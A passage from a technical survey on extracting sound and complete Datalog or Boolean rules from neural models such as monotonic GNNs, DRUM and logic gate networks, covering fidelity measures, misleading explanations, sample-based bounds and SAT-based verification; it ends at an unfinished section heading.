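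If the data for the three-input unit contain only the rows 000, 010, 110 and 111, the shortest formula that fits them is "$a$". This formula has 100% fidelity on the data but is wrong on all four other rows.

Exact rules can also be extracted without listing every row. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) converts neurons with 0/1 inputs and a yes-or-no output into decision diagrams, and can handle hundreds of inputs if the weights have limited precision. This works because many combinations of inputs lead to the same running total. With 200 inputs and whole-number weights between −10 and 10, there are at most 4,001 different totals, so a diagram only has to track these instead of $2^{200}$ combinations.

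A diagram can also be far shorter than a list of rules. The soft conjunction with one weight of 21 and twenty weights of 1 needed 184,756 rules in DNF. A diagram for the same node needs a few hundred branching points, because it only has to track how many of the twenty minor conditions fail, up to ten.

Two papers build Boolean behaviour into the network. In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026), every neuron computes a Boolean function, whereas neurons in ordinary networks typically take more than two values even on binary inputs. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) first learns a Boolean circuit, then builds a neural network that is guaranteed to give the same answers on every binary input. This guarantee may no longer hold if the network is trained further.

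### Why new facts never cancel a prediction

Truth tables can't cover a knowledge graph, because a graph can contain any number of entities. In *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (2022), Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues instead restrict how the output of a graph neural network (GNN) can change when new facts are added.

A GNN describes each entity by a list of numbers. At the start, a number is 1 if the data contain the corresponding fact about the entity and 0 otherwise. Each layer then updates the list $\mathbf{v}$ of every entity from its own numbers and those of its neighbours. In a *monotonic* GNN, the update is

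$$\mathbf{v}_{\ell} = \sigma\Big(A_\ell \mathbf{v}_{\ell-1} + \sum_{c} B_\ell^c \max_{w \in N_c(v)} \mathbf{w}_{\ell-1} + \mathbf{b}_\ell\Big)$$

where $N_c(v)$ contains the neighbours along links of type $c$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ contain no negative weights, and the function $\sigma$ never falls when its input rises. After the last layer, a threshold turns each number into a yes or no. The constants in $\mathbf{b}$ may be negative, so the network can still express "and". For example, $\max(0, x+y-1)$ is 1 only if $x$ and $y$ are both 1.

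A new fact either changes a starting number from 0 to 1 or adds a neighbour. Neither change can lower a maximum, and without negative weights an increase in one layer can't cause a decrease in the next. Adding a fact therefore never removes a prediction. Datalog has the same property, because a rule that applies to the data still applies after facts are added.

A Datalog rule can match two of its variables to the same entity, so the network's conclusions must also still hold when two entities are merged. Merging two sick contacts lowers a sum over contacts, which DRUM uses, but not a maximum, which MMDRUM uses.

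### One test for every dataset

These two properties make it possible to check a rule with a single run of the network. Take a rule that recommends a book if the user likes another book by the same author:

$$\text{recommend}(Y_2) \leftarrow \text{author}(X,Y_1) \wedge \text{author}(X,Y_2) \wedge \text{likes}(Y_1)$$

The check has three steps:

1. Replace the variables with new names, such as Dostoevsky, *Crime and Punishment* and *The Idiot*.
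2. Give the network a dataset that contains only the three resulting facts.
3. See whether it recommends *The Idiot*.

If the model does not predict the rule's conclusion from these three facts, this dataset is a counterexample and the rule is unsound. If it does, the rule is sound for every dataset, because any data the rule applies to contain the same three facts. Entities may be renamed or merged and other facts added, but none of these changes can remove the prediction.

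In principle, someone could test every possible rule this way and keep those that pass, because the list is finite if rules that differ only in their variable names count as one. Information travels at most one link per layer, and each maximum depends on one neighbour, so only a limited number of neighbours can determine a prediction. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that it is enough to test rules whose conditions branch out like a tree, up to a certain size. The program made of all sound rules of this form, applied once, derives exactly what the network predicts.

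In *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) extend the result to networks that add up the numbers from each node's neighbours. Merging entities can lower these sums, so the check needs a separate run for each way the variables can coincide, which means five runs for three variables. The rules also need inequalities to require several different neighbours.

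The program is still finite because extra neighbours eventually stop mattering. Suppose a unit needs a total of $\beta$ for a "yes", its constant is $b$, the smallest positive weight is $w$ and the smallest positive number a neighbour can have is $\varepsilon$. The number of neighbours that can matter is then at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{\beta - b}{w\,\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With $\beta = 2$, $b = -1$, $w = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is six. Six such neighbours already guarantee a "yes", and a seventh can't change it.

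### Accurate networks without a sound rule

The relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), a widely used GNN for knowledge graphs, has no such restrictions on its weights. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) studied a version that sums the values from each node's neighbours and allows negative weights.

They first looked for outputs that new facts can push down without limit. Suppose a network predicts flu when a score is at least 1, a sick contact adds 3 and each vaccinated contact subtracts 0.1. The network predicts flu for someone with one sick contact, but adding 21 vaccinated contacts lowers the score to 0.9 and cancels the prediction. No Datalog rule that concludes "flu" can be sound for this network, because wherever the rule applies, adding enough vaccinated contacts cancels the network's prediction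 while the rule still derives flu.

Morris and colleagues call such outputs *unbounded*. They searched for them by trying 1,000 random combinations of starting properties and chains of links for each network, and checking whether the weights along the chain produced a negative effect. For outputs that new facts can never lower, they tested candidate rules on small datasets, as in the book example.

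In ordinary R-GCNs, every output was unbounded in every experiment, so these networks had no sound rules, even on data that Morris and colleagues had generated with simple rules. On one dataset, most of the facts to predict followed from rules of the form "if R links X to Y, then S does too". The network was 99.66% accurate on that dataset, even though none of those rules was sound for it.

The result means that the rules can't be guaranteed to match the network on every dataset. It doesn't show that the two often disagree in practice, because the counterexamples may need far more links than any real graph contains.

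### Training for sound rules

Morris and colleagues then changed the training to set every negative weight to zero after each step. The table compares ordinary R-GCNs with these restricted networks. They made each dataset by adding the consequences of known Datalog rules to WN18RR or FB15k-237. The last column gives the share of those rules that are sound for the restricted network. For an ordinary R-GCN, the share would be 0% in every row.

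| Data and added rules | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, restricted | Known rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, "if R then S" | 98.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
| WN18RR, symmetry | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| FB15k-237, "if R then S" | 92.2% | 97.5% | 54% |
| FB15k-237, symmetry | 94.0% | 98.1% | 91% |
| WN18RR, "if R then S" and rules with exceptions | 89.0% | 66.9% | 52% |
| WN18RR, three-condition rules and rules with exceptions | 83.3% | 62.7% | 50% |

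The restriction barely lowers accuracy when the data follow rules without exceptions. In the last two rows, some conclusions hold only if a certain fact is absent. A network that never withdraws a prediction can't represent such a rule, and accuracy falls by more than 20 points.

A milder method sets only the smallest weights to zero, until more than a chosen share of the outputs can no longer fall when facts are added. On the data in the second-last row, a share of 0% lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 79.5%, and none of the known rules became sound. At 25%, accuracy fell to 71.1% and 8% of the known rules became sound. At 50%, accuracy fell to 69.6% and 30% became sound. Most of the accuracy was therefore lost before many of the rules became sound.

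On three standard benchmarks, the restricted networks were more accurate than ordinary ones. On the first version of NELL-995, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 91.9%. Morris and colleagues explain that the validation data had few usable examples for choosing the prediction threshold, so the size of this gain may be weak evidence of the restriction's effect.

### Averages and scored pairs

Removing negative weights is not enough if a network averages over each entity's neighbours, because a new neighbour can lower the average. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* proves that one such network predicts a property for an entity exactly when at least half of the entity's neighbours have it. Even first-order logic, a much richer language than Datalog, cannot express this condition.

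Averaging also means that very few rules are sound. Suppose the rule "anyone with three sick contacts is sick" is sound for such a network. The rule still applies after we add a million contacts we know nothing about, so the network must still predict illness. But the average is now practically the same as for a person with one unknown contact. The network must therefore predict illness for anyone who has any contact at all. The paper uses this argument to show that every sound rule in a broad class reduces to simpler rules that mention only an entity's own properties and the types of links it has.

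In the 2025 experiments, averaging networks without negative weights reached 100% accuracy on the symmetry data but had only 0.4 sound rules on average. On the first version of WN18RR, they were 95.5% accurate and had no sound rules. On data about universities, some sound rules were absurd, including one that has no conditions and classifies everything as a publication.

*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* removes another restriction. The 2022 networks could only predict a new link between two entities that were already linked. The 2025 networks calculate numbers for each entity and then use them to score any pair, so they can also predict links between entities that had none.

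But separate numbers for each entity may not capture how two entities are connected. Suppose Tom's mother has a brother, Ben, and Eve's mother has a brother, Dan, and the graph contains nothing else. Ben and Dan have identical surroundings, so the network gives them identical numbers. If it predicts that Ben is Tom's uncle, it must predict that Dan is too. The correct rule for uncles can be sound for this network only if a false, more general rule is also sound.

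On data built from rules, removing negative weights lowered accuracy by about 5 points with most scoring functions, but by 17 to 24 points with one called NAM. The number of sound rules is a poor measure of quality. With NAM on the first version of NELL-995, 176,836 of the 186,592 possible rules with two conditions were sound because the network predicted almost everything, but its accuracy was 53%.

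### How large exact rule sets become

The number of possible rules grows very quickly. The 2023 theorem's upper limit on the number of tree-shaped conditions is $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, for a monotonic GNN that takes only maxima, has two layers and two numbers per entity, and handles a single type of link. Most would be redundant or unsound, but an extraction procedure still has to exclude them.

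The simpler rules for averaging networks also quickly become too numerous to check as the number of relations grows. The tests on WN18RR had 15 possible conditions and 11 possible conclusions, which gives $11 \times 2^{15} = 360,448$ rules, few enough to check them all. With the 237 relations in FB15k-237, the number of rules has 75 digits. The 2025 experiments on FB15k-237 therefore covered only rules with at most one condition.

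In 2023, Tena Cucala and colleagues showed only that extracting rules was possible in principle. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues made it practical in some cases in *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back* (2026). Given one prediction, their algorithm quickly finds a short rule that derives it and is sound on every dataset. For several networks that take only maxima, they also extracted a complete equivalent Datalog program.

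For averaging networks, the general method copies everything within reach of an entity into the rule. On the university data, the resulting rules had 25 conditions on average. The method in the 2025 paper therefore searches for a simple sound rule first, and such a rule was enough for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

Boolean circuits avoid the search because their gates are already explicit, but they can still be too large to read. Wang and colleagues' *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* describes a small circuit for classifying handwritten digits that is 99.31% accurate but still has 130,000 Boolean operations after pruning. An earlier circuit with about the same accuracy has 6.2 million.

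## What crisp rules explain about the soft model

Crisp rules can explain a soft model that stays in use, or they can replace it. People call the rules interpretable in both cases, but the rules have to agree with the model only when they are meant to explain it.

### Explaining a model or replacing it

Zhou (2004) argued in *Rule Extraction* that rules extracted from an ordinary neural network can't have both perfect accuracy and perfect fidelity to the network unless the network itself is perfectly accurate. When the network gets a case wrong, rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy, and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Zhou therefore proposed ignoring fidelity when the rules will replace the network, and ignoring accuracy when they are meant to explain it. Rules that are more accurate than the network are even undesirable as an explanation, because they can't show how the network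 works.

In the 2021 graph experiments by Cingillioglu and Russo, rounding one soft model into crisp rules corrected nearly all the errors it made after training on noisy data. The rules are therefore the better choice for classifying graphs. But they explain little about why the soft model fails on one graph in nine, because they get nearly all of those graphs right.

High fidelity to a model doesn't guarantee that a simpler model can replace it well. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear model that closely matched a neural network's predictions of medical insurance costs but underperformed at predicting the actual costs.

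Rules that replace a model also need their own tests. Suppose a hospital has validated a soft model, and the crisp rules are equally accurate but give different answers for 5% of patients. Some errors now fall on different patients, so the hospital's findings about who is at risk from errors may no longer hold.

### Missing reasons and false ones

In Wang and colleagues' medical example, the model predicts that Alice has flu. If incomplete rules don't derive this prediction, the doctor has no reason for it and can't judge whether it has a sensible medical basis. The plain rules from trained DRUM models don't derive more than 93% of the models' predictions.

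Unsound rules cause a different problem, because they can lead people to react to conclusions that the model never drew. A doctor who believes that the model diagnoses every disease a symptom indicates would expect it to diagnose Alice with tuberculosis too, because she has a fever. The doctor might then order a tuberculosis test, or might decide that the model is careless and ignore its flu prediction.

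### Ninety-nine percent agreement without a single alert

Average fidelity can hide both problems when one answer is rare, as can happen in a knowledge graph. Suppose a soft model examines 10,000 cases and raises an alert in 100 of them. Rules that never raise an alert agree with it on the other 9,900, so their fidelity is 99%, but they explain none of the alerts, which are probably the only decisions anyone will ask about.

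The next table compares these rules with two other invented rule sets for the same model.

| Crisp rules | Fidelity | Model's alerts that the rules also raise | Rules' alerts that the model also raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| never alert | 99.0% | 0 of 100 | no alerts |
| alert in 200 cases | 99.0% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| alert in 50 cases | 99.5% | 50 of 100 | 50 of 50 |

The first two rule sets have the same fidelity, although one covers every alert and the other covers none. Anyone who presents rules as an explanation should therefore report fidelity separately for each class. The classes here are the model's answers, not the true labels, because the rules are meant to explain the model. The last column is also worth reporting because it shows how often the rules raise alerts that the model doesn't.

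Cohen's kappa measures agreement in a single number and corrects for chance. It is 0 when two classifiers agree only as often as their alert rates would produce by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The rule set that never alerts has a kappa of 0, and the other two have about 0.66. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules that describe large pretrained models, requires a kappa of at least 0.8, which none of the three rule sets reaches.

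Fidelity can also differ between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured the fidelity of simple models that imitate complex ones, using data on income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. For disadvantaged groups, fidelity was up to 21% below the average. Retraining the simple models with more weight on the worse-off groups reduced the differences but did not remove them.

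Such differences can make a fair model look biased, or a biased one look fair. Suppose a soft model raises alerts for 10% of men and 10% of women, but its crisp rules raise them for 10% of men and 4% of women. A reader of the rules would see a six-percentage-point bias that the model doesn't have. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion always equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, where missed alerts count as negative and extra alerts as positive.

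Even good figures for every class and group don't show whether the rules agree with the soft model on a particular decision. But the soft model is still running, so software can compare the two answers before showing a rule as the reason, and it should show no rule if they differ. With the rules that alert in 200 cases, every alert the model raised would still have a rule, and the 100 extra alerts would never appear as explanations.

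### The same answer for another reason

Agreement between the rule and the model doesn't prove that the model reached its answer by the rule. Argmax selection reduced the mail filter, with weights of 0.45 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.20 for C, to the rule "A". When a message satisfies A and B, the model and the rule both output "junk". But A alone falls short of the threshold of 0.5, so the model would have kept the message if only A had been true. A is therefore never sufficient for the model to output "junk", and when all three clauses hold, it isn't necessary either, because B and C together reach 0.55.

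The same problem can arise in Alice's case. Suppose the model predicts flu only for people who have both a matching symptom and a sick contact. A rule that derives flu from the symptom alone is unsound, but it still derives Alice's flu, so it passes the check. Removing her contact with Bob, the flu patient, from the data and running the model again exposes the error. The model no longer predicts flu for Alice, but the rule still derives it from her fever.

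Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even perfect fidelity does not solve this problem. In their proof, two features are always equal in the data. The model uses one and the explanation uses the other, so the two agree on every case.

They also tested the effect on people. Using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, they built a classifier that relied on race and gender. This "black box" classifier was itself a set of rules, so they knew exactly what it used. They then built explanations for it and showed 41 law students either the classifier or one of the explanations.

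| What the students saw | Fidelity | Students who would trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| the classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| explanation with race, gender and court history | 98.9% | 10% |
| explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| explanation with court history only | 98.2% | 88% |

"Court history" means earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students had named as the most relevant features and the classifier ignored. Each version had only about ten readers, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to the small samples.

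Discretization can unintentionally produce the same kind of omission that Lakkaraju and Bastani created to deceive. Suppose a soft model gives weight to a person's postcode and ethnicity, and the two nearly coincide in the validation data. Pruning can then drop ethnicity with almost no loss of measured performance. The remaining rule includes only the postcode, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the model ignores ethnicity.

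An approximation can also use a feature that the original model doesn't. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so the approximation could match COMPAS's scores but misrepresent how it computes them.

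High fidelity also doesn't single out one rule set as the right account, because several can fit the same model about equally well. Two rule sets that each have 95% fidelity can disagree on up to 10% of cases. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) trained copies of neural networks on US census data and searched among the high-fidelity copies for ones that conflicted. Some pairs gave different predictions for up to 10% of individuals.

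Researchers call agreement on outputs external fidelity and agreement on the decision process internal fidelity. According to *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, internal fidelity is hard to assess, and a common substitute is to check whether the model and the rules rank the input features in the same order of importance. The mail filter's soft model and the rule "A" would fail this test because the rule gives B and C no importance.

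Soft rule systems have an advantage here because their crisp rules come from parts of the model that anyone can inspect and switch off. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* disables the parts of the model that a proposed rule doesn't mention, to rule out explanations that match the model's outputs but not its mechanism. The equivalent for a soft rule model is to set the discarded weights to zero, leave the others unchanged, and run the case again. In the mail filter, the output for a message that satisfies A and B would drop from 0.80 to 0.45, which shows that the rule "A" was not the whole reason for the original output.

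### What tests of interpretability have measured

Published tests of extracted rules often measure something other than agreement with the model. In the 2019 DRUM study by Sadeghian and colleagues, two students looked for false rules in lists of rules about family relations produced by DRUM and Neural LP. They did not know which system had produced each list, which made the comparison fairer, but they were not asked to compare the rules with the models' predictions.

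One of Neural LP's three highest-ranked rules for "son" was that a person's brother is also their son. The rule is false, and the students would have been right to reject it. But a user who wonders why the model lists brothers as sons needs to see it. Removing it would make the list of rules look better but explain less of the model's behavior. The study is reasonable evidence that DRUM learned truer rules than Neural LP, but it provides no evidence that DRUM's rules describe DRUM better than Neural LP's rules describe Neural LP.

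In 2026, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic*, extracted rules from neural networks for two medical tasks, breast cancer diagnosis and diabetes prediction. They trained a decision tree to imitate each network, turned the tree into rules and then looked for a smaller set that performed well. They caution that the tree only approximates the network, and they list fidelity among the measures they report. But their results give no value for it. They do give accuracies, and these limit how often the rules and the network can disagree:

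| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, accuracy | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules, accuracy | 89% (14 rules) | 72% (31 rules) |
| Selected rules, accuracy | 92% (4 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |
| Possible disagreement between selected rules and network | 2% to 14% | 4% to 50% |

Given the accuracies for diabetes, the rules could match the network on 96% of cases or on only half, which is no better than chance.

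The rule selection also suits rules meant to replace the network better than rules meant to explain it. One procedure removes each rule in turn and labels it harmful if accuracy rises without it. Removing three such rules from the breast cancer set raised accuracy from 89% to 92%. But the rules came from a tree that imitates the network, so a harmful rule may correctly describe a mistake the network makes, and an auditor would want to keep it. Measuring agreement with the network before and after each removal would show which rules to keep for an audit.

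A more direct test of an explanation is to ask people to predict what the model will do. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. The same test would suit crisp rules. A reader given the rule "A" would predict that a message satisfying only A goes to junk, but the soft model keeps it.

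### Must an approximate explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it, and no one would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong can't fully trust it on any prediction. An approximate explanation also adds work, since there are two models to check for faults. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

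The first half of this argument applies to the restricted models that have exact rules. MMDRUM's crisp rules give the same answers as MMDRUM, so a user could run the rules and discard the weights. The rules are a correct explanation even if they are too long to read, and even though the weights are still useful for training.

The second half doesn't account for rules that are sound but incomplete. With a high enough cut-off, DRUM's plain rules miss most of the model's predictions, but in one round they never derive anything the model doesn't predict. Their only failures are missing predictions, which users can see. The worry about unknown errors applies to unsound rules, and even for those, the comparison of answers described above finds every case where the outputs differ. It can't find cases where the outputs agree for different reasons, so Rudin's objection remains strong for those cases.

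Defenders of approximate explanations argue that they can be useful despite being inexact. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to simplified scientific models, which help people understand even though they are false in some respects. It adds that users must know where an explanation departs from the model it explains. An average fidelity of 98% doesn't meet this condition, because it doesn't identify the 2% of cases where the two disagree. For a single soft conjunction, however, a truth table can list every departure.

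Hatherley and colleagues rely more on results. Human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement either, and people use them anyway. The researchers cite a 2024 study in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when heat maps showed them which image areas had influenced the system. They acknowledge other studies in which explanations increased overreliance or failed to reveal that a model was using a spurious correlation. The lung study shows that an inexact explanation can help, but because it tested heat maps, we can't predict from it whether rounded rules would help too.

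Rudin advises using an interpretable model from the start. One example is a model with three rules about age and past crimes that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Many soft rule systems allow this, since users can deploy the crisp rules if they perform well enough and then have no second model to explain. Users can't do this when rounding destroys performance, as it did for the 200 bird species.

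### Uses that tolerate a gap

Rules can be useful for finding hypotheses even when they depart far from the soft model. If a rule suggests that two genes act together, a biologist will test this in the laboratory, and the result won't depend on whether the model followed the rule. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that outside evidence is necessary even when an explanation is faithful. An accurate model and a faithful explanation of it can suggest how the world works but can't establish it, because a model can predict outcomes well without reproducing the process that causes them. For example, MMDRUM's rule that makes a man his own brother is false, although it is faithful to the model.

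Crisp rules can help engineers debug a soft model even when they don't match it exactly. If a rule contains a suspicious condition, an engineer can change that condition in a few cases and see whether the soft model's answers change. If they don't, the engineer has only lost some time. But the model may still have a problem when the rules contain no suspicious conditions, because discretization may have removed the condition that matters.

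People who work with the model every day can use approximate rules to predict its answers if they know the rules' fidelity for each class and the kinds of cases where the rules fail. Someone who only wants a rough idea of which features matter can accept more error than a doctor who must decide when to overrule the model.

A rule given as the reason for an individual decision can depart much less from the model. A bank might tell an applicant that the model rejected a loan application because of an unpaid bill. If the applicant pays the bill and the model rejects the application again, the explanation has failed, even if its average fidelity is high. Hatherley and colleagues describe a similar problem with a manager who blames the budget for a decision made for private reasons. The budget may be a good justification, but finding more money wouldn't change the decision. Before giving the applicant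 a rule, the bank should run the soft model on the application with the bill paid and everything else unchanged.

Crisp rules can show that a soft model never does something only if they match the model exactly. If a regulator asks whether the model ever raises an alert because of a patient's ethnicity, rules that agree with it on 99.9% of past cases can't answer the question, because an exception may be among the remaining 0.1% or among patients the model hasn't seen yet.

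## What a proof about crisp rules guarantees

The regulator's question compares two patients who differ only in ethnicity, and rules can answer it only if they match the soft model in both directions. Many other properties need a match in only one direction, and which direction depends on whether the property forbids or requires an output.

### Prohibitions need complete rules, obligations need sound ones

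As before, $T_R(D)$ is the set of facts that the rules derive from a dataset $D$, and $T_M(D)$ is the set that the model predicts. Suppose someone has proved that the rules never derive a fact X from any dataset. If the rules are complete, meaning that $T_M(D) \subseteq T_R(D)$ for every $D$, then the model never predicts X either. Without completeness, the model may predict X even though the rules never derive it.

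Suppose the rules derive Y on every dataset that satisfies a condition Z. If the rules are sound, then $T_R(D) \subseteq T_M(D)$, so the model also outputs Y on those datasets. Completeness alone doesn't guarantee this, because complete rules may derive facts that the model doesn't predict.

The soft mail filter flags messages that satisfy at least two of the clauses A, B and C. The crisp rule "A and B" is sound for it but incomplete. Clause A requires the sender to be a stranger, so the rule provably never flags a message from someone the user knows. The soft model does flag such a message if it satisfies B and C. The rule's guarantee to flag every message that satisfies A and B also holds for the model. With the complete but unsound rule "A or B", the guarantee that holds for both is that they never flag a message that satisfies neither A nor B. Only the rule flags every message that satisfies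 A.

Counterexamples require the opposite guarantee from proofs. If the rules derive a forbidden fact from some dataset, the model will necessarily derive it too only if the rules are sound.

| Result about the rules | Holds for the soft model if the rules are |
|---|---|
| they never derive X | complete |
| they always derive Y when Z holds | sound |
| they derive the forbidden X from some dataset | sound |
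| they fail to derive the required Y from some dataset | complete |
| whenever they derive X, they also derive Y | complete for X and sound for Y |
| changing one attribute never changes the answer | sound and complete |

The last row covers the regulator's question. If the model raises an alert for one patient, completeness guarantees that the rules do too. The proof about the rules guarantees that they also raise an alert for an otherwise identical patient of another ethnicity, and soundness guarantees that the model does the same.

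The rules only have to match the model on the outputs and datasets that the property mentions. Whether the proof needs soundness or completeness also depends on which answer the rules describe. If a filter labels every message either "junk" or "keep", its rules can list the conditions for "keep". "Never junk" then means "always keep", so proving it requires soundness instead of completeness.

### A program that never diagnoses flu

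With a high enough cut-off, DRUM's plain rules are sound but derive less than 7% of the model's predictions. Any obligation proved about one round of these rules also holds for the model, but a prohibition may not. In the household example with a prediction threshold of 0.8, the extracted program is empty. An empty program is sound for every model and satisfies every prohibition, including one against ever diagnosing flu, but the DRUM model diagnoses flu in anyone with two sick contacts.

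Proving that DRUM never predicts certain facts requires a different program. In the DRUM models that Wang and colleagues analyse, a fact can score above a positive threshold only if some chain with a positive weight matches, so the program of all such chains is complete. But a softmax gives every relation a positive weight, so this program contains every possible chain up to the length limit. It is enough to prove little more than that the model links two different entities only if a path within that limit connects them.

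A stronger result holds when the data are limited so that the chains have at most $K$ matches in total between any two entities. If every matching chain has a weight of at most $\beta/K$, the score can't exceed the threshold $\beta$. Keeping all chains with a weight above $\beta/K$ is therefore enough for completeness on such data. With a threshold of 0.8 and at most ten matches, the cut-off is 0.08. The household example then keeps two rules, one for contacts who have the disease and one for housemates who have it. These rules are complete for such data, so the model never predicts flu for someone who has neither a sick contact nor a sick housemate.

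This program is unsound because it derives flu from a single sick housemate. It supports prohibitions but not obligations, so a user who needs both guarantees could extract two programs from the same model.

### Guarantees from samples

Without a proof that links the rules to the model, people can compare the two on test cases. Suppose they draw $n$ cases independently and find no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

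$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand cases without a disagreement therefore give an upper bound of 0.3% on the disagreement rate, and a bound of one in a million requires three million such cases. One disagreement in $n$ cases raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$.

The bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the cases. A test on last year's patients gives no bound for a new clinic or for inputs chosen to cause disagreement. It also doesn't show how closely the rules match the model within small groups. If one patient in 10,000 has a certain condition, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none of them, so the rules could disagree with the model on every such patient without the test detecting it.

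Small rates add up when a system makes many decisions in a row. If a controller disagrees with its rules on 0.1% of steps, independently, the chance of at least one disagreement in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If the rules disagree with the model independently on 0.1% of steps, a proof about the rules covers only about 37% of 1,000-step runs from beginning to end. Testing 1,000 steps without finding a disagreement isn't enough to establish a rate that low. It gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%, and at that rate another 1,000 steps would have a 95% chance of containing a disagreement. To get that chance below 1% with the same confidence, a tester needs about 298,000 independent steps without a disagreement.

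Steps in a real run are not independent. A controller that disagrees with its rules in one state will often disagree in the next, almost identical state, so disagreements cluster and fewer runs contain one than independence would predict. The first disagreement can also take the controller into situations that the rules would never have reached, where the measured rate no longer applies. Testing whole runs avoids the assumption that steps are independent. If $n$ independent runs contain no disagreement, then at most about $3/n$ of all runs contain one, with the same 95% confidence.

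The same calculation applies to tests of safety. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, simulated 1,000 runs of a car that has to steer around two obstacles. None was unsafe, which puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of unsafe runs. Their formal check still failed because it found a possible collision at the third time step. The collision may not be real, since the check overestimates where the car can go. The check passed once they changed the controller's action in 39 small regions, several of which the sampled runs had almost never visited.

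### Running the rules instead of the model

If users deploy the crisp rules instead of the soft model, the proof applies directly to the program that runs. The fidelity gap between the rules and the model then affects only how well that program performs.

Another option is to run the soft model and the rules together. If the system outputs X only when both do, it never outputs X when the rules don't, so every prohibition on X that holds for the rules also holds for the system. If it outputs Y whenever either does, it also meets every obligation to output Y that the rules meet. Requiring agreement discards many of the model's outputs when the rules cover as little as DRUM's plain rules do. Engineers use a related device called a shield, which monitors a controller as it runs and overrides its unsafe actions.

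In all of these arrangements, the proof takes the conditions in the rules as given. If a neural network decides from a camera image whether "pedestrian ahead" is true, a proof that the rules trigger braking whenever that condition is true doesn't cover pedestrians the network misses.

### Checking a circuit with a SAT solver

A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a Boolean formula, or proves that there are none. It suits discretized logic gate networks because each gate translates into a few clauses. For a gate that computes $c$ as "$a$ and $b$", they are

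$$(\neg c \vee a) \wedge (\neg c \vee b) \wedge (c \vee \neg a \vee \neg b)$$

All three clauses hold only if $c$ has the right value. The user writes the whole circuit this way and adds the negation of the property. If the solver finds values that satisfy every clause, they are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the property holds for every input. To test whether a protected attribute can change a decision, the user joins two copies of the circuit that share all other inputs and asks the solver for a case in which their outputs differ.

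*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) introduces such an encoding for fairness and robustness (whether small changes to an input can change the answer). According to the paper, logic gate networks are easier to verify than ordinary neural networks because they are sparsely connected and use gates instead of multiplications.

The main obstacle for the solver is the number of input combinations it may have to rule out, which doubles with every extra input bit. The length of the formula is a smaller problem. A gate with two inputs needs at most four clauses, so the smallest of the image classifiers that Petersen and colleagues built in 2022, with 48,000 gates, needs at most 192,000 clauses per copy, plus those that compare the class totals.

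Discretization can also make the deployed circuit less accurate than the soft model. In the studies described earlier, the loss was almost zero for handwritten digits but about three percentage points for small photographs in some deeper networks.

Solvers can have bugs, so an answer is more trustworthy if it can be checked independently. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that produce, with each answer, a proof that a separate program can check. In a binarized network, every neuron's inputs and output are single bits, so the network can be translated into a Boolean formula. The tools gave fully certified answers to 99% of yes-or-no questions and 86% of questions about how many inputs have a property. The best earlier tools reached 62% and 4%.

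### Controllers that are circuits from the start

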